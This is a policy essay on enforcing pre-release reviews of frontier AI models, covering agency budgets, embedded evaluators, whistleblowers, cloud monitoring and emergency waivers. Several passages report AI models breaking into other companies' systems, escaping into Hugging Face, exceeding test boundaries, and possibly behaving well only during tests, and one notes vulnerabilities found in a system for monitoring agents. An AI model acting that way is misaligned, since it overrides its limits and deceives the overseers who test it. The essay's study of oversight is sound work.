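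Open-model developers could fairly object that officials might then block their releases forever by never deciding. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people affected by an agency's delay can sue to force it to take an action the law requires, but not one the law leaves to its discretion. The AI law would therefore have to require officials to decide by a set date. A lawsuit would still be slow compared with the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

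### What drug deadlines did to approvals

Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. The best-known evidence comes from the target dates the FDA accepted in return for fees. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, although no law required the agency to meet its deadlines.

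In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest label warning.

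The study first reported rates of 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter corrected the rates to 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too.

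The agency replied that it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. Only 28% did in Carpenter's corrected data, so the two sides evidently classified approvals differently.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using approvals going back to 1950. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals of ordinary drugs peaked around the twelfth month until 1997, when the deadline moved to ten months and the peak moved with it. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced. Drugs approved in the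 last two months before a deadline also had about three times the odds of a later black-box warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed the safety findings. After correcting what they described as clear errors in the data and allowing for factors that the 2012 study had left out, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal in 2008.

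There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when drugs were approved, but nobody has settled whether they made the decisions worse. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for each drug's novelty and the disease it treated, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Their account of the pressure on officials plausibly applies to AI too. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, while the harm from a bad decision appears slowly if at all. But a drug whose review ran late stayed off the market, so the FDA's position was closest to prior approval with a target date. Under the American AI Security Act, an NSA team that was running out of time wouldn't need to rush an approval, because the developer could release the model anyway. The team might rush out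 a list of restrictions or let the deadline pass.

### Nine models a month

How often the review period runs out before testing is finished depends on how many models arrive and how many people can test them. By a rough count, American developers announced nine frontier models in September 2026. About three were new flagships, such as GPT-6 Astra, and the rest were updates or smaller versions. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders can't tell which of the nine exceeded 10^26 operations. A law that also covers substantial modifications could plausibly apply to all nine.

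The number of reviews under way at once is the number that begin each month multiplied by the number of months each one takes. If nine begin each month, nine will be under way at once when each takes 30 days, and eighteen when each takes 60.

If each review occupies 25 specialists, as in the earlier cost estimate, nine reviews would need 225 people and eighteen would need 450. The Washington think tank IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, so the staff would cost about $79 million a year for nine reviews and $158 million for eighteen.

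CAISI's $10 million wouldn't come close to covering either. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House requested $28 million for 2027. A bill that the House science committee approved would provide $20 million a year, although FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the office needs close to $100 million. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised that much, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. IFP estimates that a fully equipped office would cost $84 million.

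| Yearly budget | Specialists it could pay | 25-person reviews at once |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026) | 28 | 1 |
| $20 million (House committee bill) | 57 | 2 |
| $28 million (White House request) | 80 | 3 |
| $84 million (IFP estimate) | 240 | 9 |
| $100 million (Great American AI Act draft) | 285 | 11 |

The table overstates CAISI's capacity for testing, because the office also has to pay for computing power and managers, write standards and study Chinese models. More money wouldn't immediately bring in testers, either. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee in July that such experts could easily earn more in private companies.

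Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that developers credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but one would expect such a difference given the gap in staffing.

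The American AI Security Act would give the work to the NSA, which is far larger. But the agency's hacking specialists already have other jobs, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether it had assigned enough of them to the reviews.

### Deciding which models need a full review

CAISI could come much closer to managing on $28 million if it gave most of its attention to the models most likely to be dangerous. Testers could run automated tests during the first few days, compare the results with those of models already reviewed, and sort the new models as follows.

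- A model gets a full review if it is clearly better than any reviewed model at hacking or at helping with weapons. So does any highly capable model whose weights the developer plans to publish, even if it has changed little since the last review.
- An update that has changed only slightly since its last full test gets a short check of its new abilities and its filters.
- A smaller model that does worse than a reviewed one on every dangerous task, and has equally strong safeguards, needs only notice.

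De Mooy also proposes that officials consider how widely the developer plans to deploy the model. A modest improvement matters more in a product with hundreds of millions of users than in one that ten laboratories use.

Suppose the three flagships from September get full reviews, which occupy 75 people, and the other six each get a ten-day check by a team of five. Two of those checks are under way at any time, so they occupy another ten people. The total is 85 people and about $30 million a year, slightly more than the White House requested.

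A model could be put in the wrong group. IFP notes that evaluators must experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best, and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. A few days of automated tests can therefore underestimate a model's abilities, and a developer in a hurry would welcome a low score. Officials could discourage developers from taking advantage of this by choosing one of the six smaller cases at random each month for a full review. That would take another 25 people, at a cost of almost $9 million a year.

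### When the reviewers can't keep up

Without triage, CAISI could complete about three of the nine reviews each month on the requested budget. If models were released by default when the review period ran out, the other six would reach the public without a full review. The law would seem to be working, since every developer would have submitted its model and waited. Congress could at least require officials to announce each review that was unfinished when its period ran out.

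Extending reviews wouldn't help if the agency lacks staff. Doubling the review period would leave the same testers with eighteen open reviews instead of nine, with half as many people on each for twice as long. The law should therefore accept an unresolved question about the model as grounds for an extension, but not the agency's workload.

Under prior approval, the queue would grow by six models a month. After six months, 36 would be waiting, and the next model submitted would wait a year for its review to start. Developers would lobby hard for exceptions, with some justification.

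A long queue also makes it easier to justify an emergency waiver. The limited waiver proposed for the hospital attacks requires the Commerce Secretary to find that models already on sale wouldn't be enough. If the newest approved model is a year old, that will often be true. Each waiver would also leave the testers with one fewer urgent case to finish, so an agency that was far behind would have little reason to object.

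## Which enforcement designs hold up under pressure?

An agency that can't keep up with its reviews can get others to do part of the enforcing. It can place evaluators inside the companies, make executives certify what they submit, protect employees who report cheating, and have cloud providers watch for large training runs. It still needs penalties and some way to halt a model. Most of these measures work tolerably when nobody is in a hurry. It is less certain that the people responsible will act when a rival has just launched or hackers are shutting down hospitals.

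### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months and can examine a model long before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic started voluntary programmes of this kind in autumn 2026, after their models broke into other companies' systems.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders more freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and one, the biosecurity non-profit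 SecureBio, needs the company's approval to publish.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. But nobody from the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

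The blogger TheZvi describes further limits in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what an enforcement agency would most want to know. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

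Outside reviewers sometimes publish findings that a company won't like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey. In October METR announced that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

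The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was less reassuring. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about that risk.

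The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, a summary of an early review of the programme. Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, who visit control rooms and read operators' logbooks, the NRC says. To keep them objective, the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and moves them after at most seven years (NRC, 2022). In a staff paper, the NRC (1997) said the limit, then five years, appeared to have helped, though the agency was judging its own policy.

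Resident inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that tubes through the lid of the reactor vessel were cracking. Its staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of December, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, ranks this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident.

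A picture in GAO (2004) shows the rust and boric acid that the resident inspector saw on the lid in 2000. A task force described in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. The agency's inspector general blamed the delayed inspection largely on concern for the operator's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that finding, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

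A plant may keep running even when an on-site inspector has seen a warning sign and the agency has the power to act on it. A law for AI could at least require officials to answer an embedded evaluator's warning in writing within three days. Officials would then find it harder to ignore a warning on the grounds that a shutdown looked expensive.

Effective review also depends on having enough staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a security specialist says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse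 than a human researcher's.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire has a different reason to stay on good terms with a developer, because it might one day sell itself to one. TheZvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

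METR is in a stronger position because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to work without a developer's fee. But the developer still decides whether METR gets access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The research on whether such fees make auditors more lenient is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for other services were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. But DeFond,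 Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no evidence that these fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. The Gujarat pollution experiment is better evidence because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, and its results clearly support taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

Making developers pay for evaluations is probably less harmful than letting them choose their evaluators. Nuclear operators cover most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees of about $5 million a year for each reactor, but no operator can replace an inspector it dislikes. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. It also suggests pooled funding and a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at AI companies.

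The field is small, and fewer good people would become assessors if everyone who assessed a developer had to wait two years before joining the industry. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of California's law, lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who is now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the work.

Insurers could be another source of pressure, because they want to know the real risk of any accident they would have to pay for. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would make such insurance possible. But insurers would presumably cap their coverage far below the cost of a catastrophe, so they would have little reason to pay for tests of the worst dangers.

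### Making executives sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Anthropic's framework has a milder version of this rule. Developers would certify each year that they had complied with their own safety framework, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. They would also have to name the officer mainly responsible, though Anthropic's framework doesn't say that this person would be personally liable.

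Studies of the American certification rule give limited support for copying it. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that when executives of large companies were required to certify their accounts in summer 2002, investors barely reacted to who had signed on time. Hirtle (2006) found that bank shares did rise when executives certified, which suggests that investors learn more from certification when a business is opaque, and AI developers are at least as opaque as banks.

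Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act passed, companies relied less on accounting tricks to improve their earnings and more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending. The act changed many rules at once, so the certificates may not have caused this shift. Still, an executive at an AI company who has to certify that he has disclosed every alarming test result could respond similarly, by ordering fewer tests.

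Convictions are also hard to get. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of hospitals and clinics, was the first chief executive charged under the act, over a multi-billion-dollar accounting fraud. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

A certificate works best when it states narrow facts that the signer can check. Nobody can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, but a developer's chief executive could certify that testers received the same model that customers will get, and that the company withheld no test results from them. That gives the company's lawyers a good reason to ask the engineers, even before a rushed launch, whether both statements are true.

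Directors can also have a duty that helps them refuse to launch a model. When OpenAI restructured, California and Delaware required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, in decisions about safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of 20 concessions. A director who wants to delay a launch can at least cite this requirement.

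### Employees who report cheating

An employee usually knows about a doctored test before any official does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But most of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or responsibilities.

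Retaliation is already an issue in AI. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, that fear makes embedded evaluation less useful, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them what to look for.

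Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal reporting channels and ban retaliation against people who report in good faith to the agency "or other appropriate recipients". A law should name licensed evaluators among those recipients, so that engineers know they are protected when they report concerns to one in good faith.

Whistleblowers' rewards depend on the size of the fine. The American financial regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. Even if California paid the same share of its maximum fine of $1 million, an engineer who may own millions of dollars of shares in the company would get at most $300,000. At the EU's rate of 3% of turnover, our company's maximum fine is $600 million, and the smallest reward would be $60 million. That is enough to tempt people to make weak accusations, so a cap would be sensible.

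A percentage reward also gives nothing to an engineer who reports a planned violation the day before the launch, because the company never pays a fine. The same engineer could become rich by reporting it afterward. A fixed payment for information that stops an unlawful release would be better. The agency also needs someone on duty at night to take reports.

### What cloud providers can see

Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months, assuming each runs at 40% of its maximum speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. A developer that rents the chips can't hide use on this scale from its cloud provider. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. *Governing Through the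 Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggested that providers could also verify developers' claims and sometimes help enforce the rules.

For a release review, the provider could refuse to serve a covered model to customers until the agency confirmed that the model had been tested. This would stop a launch that openly skipped the review, without anyone having to calculate a fine.

But the most important developers often don't rent all their computing power. Google and xAI run their own data centres. When a developer does rent, the provider may also be an investor in it, as Amazon is in Anthropic. Amazon's report about Fable in June shows that an investor won't always stay silent. It also shows how much damage a report can do, so a provider that sells competing models could use a reporting duty against its rivals.

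A cloud provider can count the chips and hours a customer uses, but it can't easily tell what the customer is computing without looking at confidential data. An efficient model such as DeepSeek's V3 could go unnoticed. Cutting off a model would also cut off the hospitals that use it. Providers should therefore report large training runs automatically but refuse service only when an official or a judge orders it.

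### Sanctions that officials will use

Davis-Besse also illustrates why an agency needs something between a letter and a shutdown. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended a pyramid of sanctions. A regulator begins with persuasion and warnings, moves on to fines if a company doesn't cooperate, and finally suspends or revokes its licence. The threat of severe sanctions gives companies a reason to cooperate while the regulator is still relying on persuasion.

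Anthropic's framework has a similar structure. Fines would rise with repeated violations and global revenue. The agency could then bar a developer from deploying more covered models until the developer fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

A mild first penalty makes sense for a late report but much less for a skipped review, because a developer in a race might need to skip only one, and the extra sales can exceed the fine, as the earlier calculation showed. If the company in our example launched without a review, officials could order it to stop accepting new customers that day and to withdraw the model within a week unless testing had begun. Existing users would have time to switch, and the company would lose the new sales it had launched early to get.

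### Who should be able to halt a model?

An agency can act within hours and has staff who understand the tests. But it can also act without publishing its reasons or treating similar models alike, as the Commerce Department did in its order against Fable. If the department had published its criteria, Anthropic's rivals would have known whether to expect similar orders.

Courts are more independent but usually slower. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but judges may disagree. MeriTalk reports that a judge in California temporarily blocked Pentagon restrictions on Anthropic, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt them.

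Anthropic's October draft would have avoided conflicting rulings by sending every case to a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts notes that the draft would also have barred every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. If Commerce didn't want to sue, nobody else in the federal government could have acted.

The company's June framework offered more options. One would let an agency act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator having had too little time or having found a significant catastrophic risk, and not on officials' own view of a model's danger. This makes political abuse harder, but if an evaluator with good access missed a danger, officials who spotted it would have to let the model stay on the market.

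Combining the two powers looks better than using either alone. The agency could halt a model immediately, with written reasons, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge upheld it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order of 12 June in court by 26 June, four days before it actually lifted the controls. Judges may still defer to officials on technical questions, but they would at least have seen the reasons for the order.

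None of this helps when the official who can order the halt wants the model released. To cover that case, the law has to let someone else, such as a state attorney general, go to court.

### Forty-eight hours

Suppose it is 9 a.m. on a Monday. A rival released a stronger model overnight, and hackers have been shutting down the control systems of American water companies since Sunday. Our company has a new model that is very good at finding and fixing software flaws, but no official has tested it. The chief executive and the minister in charge of reviews (in the United States, perhaps the Commerce Secretary) both want to release it publicly by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

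Under an open-waiver law, a company can be fined up to 3% of its turnover for skipping the usual 30-day review, but the minister may waive the review "in the national interest". The minister signs a one-sentence waiver at noon on Monday, and the model is on sale that evening. The company faces no fine, which could otherwise have reached $600 million, because the waiver makes the launch legal.

Some water companies benefit from getting help quickly. But the hackers can open accounts too, and nobody has checked whether the model can also help someone make a pathogen. The waiver never expires, so nobody has to finish the review. If the minister had hesitated, the chief executive might have launched anyway, betting that no government would heavily fine the company that had just helped restore the water supply.

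A limited-release law would make the two days go differently.

1. By 3 p.m. on Monday, the minister signs a written finding like the one proposed for the hospital attacks, including why models already on sale wouldn't be enough. The rival's launch doesn't count as a reason. It even weakens the case, because the water companies might be able to use the rival's model. Suppose that model's filters refuse the work they need.
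2. Officials then have 30 hours for an emergency test. They run automated tests of hacking and biological abilities, compare the results with those of reviewed models, and check that the company can cut off an account within minutes. The chief executive certifies that they have the same model the defenders will get.
3. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday, if the tests reveal no greater danger than the attack itself, forty named water companies get access through our company's servers. The company doesn't publish the weights.
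4. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Congress has the finding and the results, with any sensitive details in a classified annex.
5. The full 30-day review begins. The defenders' access lapses after 14 days without a new finding, and the public launch waits for the review to finish.

The defenders get the model about a day later than under the open waiver, and if the attack is poisoning people, some could die because of the delay. The law could let a few water companies start using the model on Monday afternoon with officials watching. It would also need a rule for what happens if the tests are inconclusive on Tuesday night, because without one a nervous agency could keep everyone waiting.

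The emergency test is another weak point. Thirty hours may be enough to find that a model is much better than its predecessors at designing pathogens, but is unlikely to be enough to expose one that behaves well only during tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little about behaviour outside the specific settings of a test. The defenders would also be putting an agent with relaxed hacking filters near the controls of a water system, where an escape like the one that hit Hugging Face could make the emergency worse.

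Accounts can be stolen even when access is limited. If each of the 40 companies gives 50 people an account, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen during the two weeks, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 86%. With 10 people per company, it falls to 33%. There would also be pressure to expand the list, since banks and phone companies can call themselves defenders and our company would like them as customers. A limit on the number of accounts would help, as long as officials enforce it.

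The largest weakness is that the minister and the chief executive still want the same thing. The company could launch to the public on Wednesday in breach of the law, and the minister could decline to enforce it, as happened with TikTok. Congress would know, but passing a new law takes far longer than two days. A state attorney general with a right to sue could ask a judge for a temporary order that morning. She would need evidence quickly, probably from the written finding, an embedded evaluator or an engineer who called her.

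The limited-release law therefore also fails if enough people want it to. But they would have to break it openly, which someone could challenge in court, whereas the open-waiver law lets the minister and the company do the same thing legally with one signature.

### Objections to stronger enforcement

IFP estimates that each specialist would cost $350,000 a year, so 25 resident evaluators would cost $8.75 million, or about 0.04% of our company's annual revenue. The same team would cost a developer with revenue of $500 million 1.75% of its revenue, so smaller developers should probably share evaluators or have fewer of them.

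Outside testing also creates less obvious security risks. Every outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target. METR has reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, though it believes no sensitive information was lost. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during tests at two outside partners.

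Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Rotation and random assignment reduce the influence of friendships and repeat business, but the experts who write the standards will often have worked for the companies that must meet them. Large developers may also support requirements that they can afford and newcomers can't. This is a reason to scrutinize Anthropic's proposals, though several, such as random assignment, would reduce the company's own control.

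The risk of political abuse is a good argument against giving officials unlimited power to block models. The argument is strongest against prior approval, because officials can block a model just by not responding. A halt that requires written reasons and lapses without a judge's approval is much harder to abuse, but 14 days off the market can still badly hurt a company when a lead over competitors lasts about seven weeks. Someone who distrusts every likely administration could reasonably prefer a law that only requires disclosure, and accept that some dangerous models will be released.

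Developers may also threaten to move. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. If the law applies to anyone who offers a model to Americans, a developer that moved its headquarters would also have to give up its American customers to escape it. Moving would help more with internal deployment. A company could train its best model in a data centre abroad, use it there to build the next one, and offer neither in the United States. Embedded evaluators could follow the model only if the other government let them in.
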